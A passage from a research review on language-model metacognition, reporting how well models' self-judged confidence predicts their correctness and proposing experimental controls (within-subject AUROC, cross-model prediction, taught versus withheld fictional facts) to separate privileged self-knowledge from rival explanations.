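The shared scale was only a moderate guide to real difficulty. Across all the factual questions, its correlation with a similar scale based on the models' performance was 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models on both confidence and performance. Some of this drop is inevitable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range, which weakens almost any correlation. But a user choosing between models most needs a reliable judgement on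 the questions that remain.

Even when a model judged itself repeatedly, its judgements could predict its correctness less well than a consensus of models. Claude 3 Haiku judged each factual question 20 times, and its share of yes replies predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgement of all the models. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier company summary of the project, reports that varying the strength of one steering vector in Mistral-7B reproduced the yes-or-no patterns of 19 other models with roughly 80% agreement.

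The hypothesis is therefore well supported for untrained reports about factual questions, though the test may overstate how much the models agree. Removing the passages probably left some questions that no model could answer, and yes-or-no answers hide differences in confidence on the same side of the cut-off. Moran and Whiting did not train the models to judge themselves, so their results don't rule out that such training could bring out the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found.

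### Controls for the rival explanations

A study of transfer between formats could control for each of these explanations in the new format, both before and after training.

| Rival explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows which subjects it is good at | Score individual questions within one subject | AUROC is near 0.5 |
| The model judges difficulty for models in general | Train a second model to predict the first one's results | The second model predicts them equally well |
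| The model judges how familiar or difficult a question looks | Teach new facts to the model and withhold similar ones | Confidence is equal for taught and withheld facts |
| The model tracks its output consistency | Compare reliably wrong answers with reliably right ones | Confidence is equally high for both |

A model's AUROC can be very different when it is computed within one subject instead of across several. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 geography questions and 30 of 100 law questions correctly, and gives a confidence of 0.9 to every geography question and 0.3 to every law question. Its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.81. Within either subject it is 0.5, the same as chance, because the model gives the same confidence to the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

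The second model needs as much training data as the first, and each model should predict both itself and the other. Researchers should separately score the questions on which the models' results differ, because a private signal can go unnoticed when the results agree. Each model should also predict the other's consistency. If it does so as well as the other model predicts its own, consistency tracking is not evidence of privileged access either.

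Teaching a model new facts can help test whether its confidence tracks what it knows or how hard a question looks. An experimenter could invent birthplaces for 200 fictional people, then teach one copy of a model the first hundred and another copy the rest. The questions would all look alike, so if confidence tracks knowledge, each copy should be confident only about the people it was taught. Giving each copy a different half controls for one half being easier. But teaching a fact makes a model's answers both more consistent and more accurate, so this experiment can't show which of the two its confidence tracks.

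An experimenter can compare questions that a model reliably gets wrong with questions that it gets right just as consistently. If the model is less confident in the wrong answers, it has some information about its errors beyond how much its answers vary. The test is fair only for errors that the model could detect in principle, such as a common misconception whose correction also appeared in the training data. If every text in the training data contained the same mistake, the model would have no evidence that its answer was wrong.
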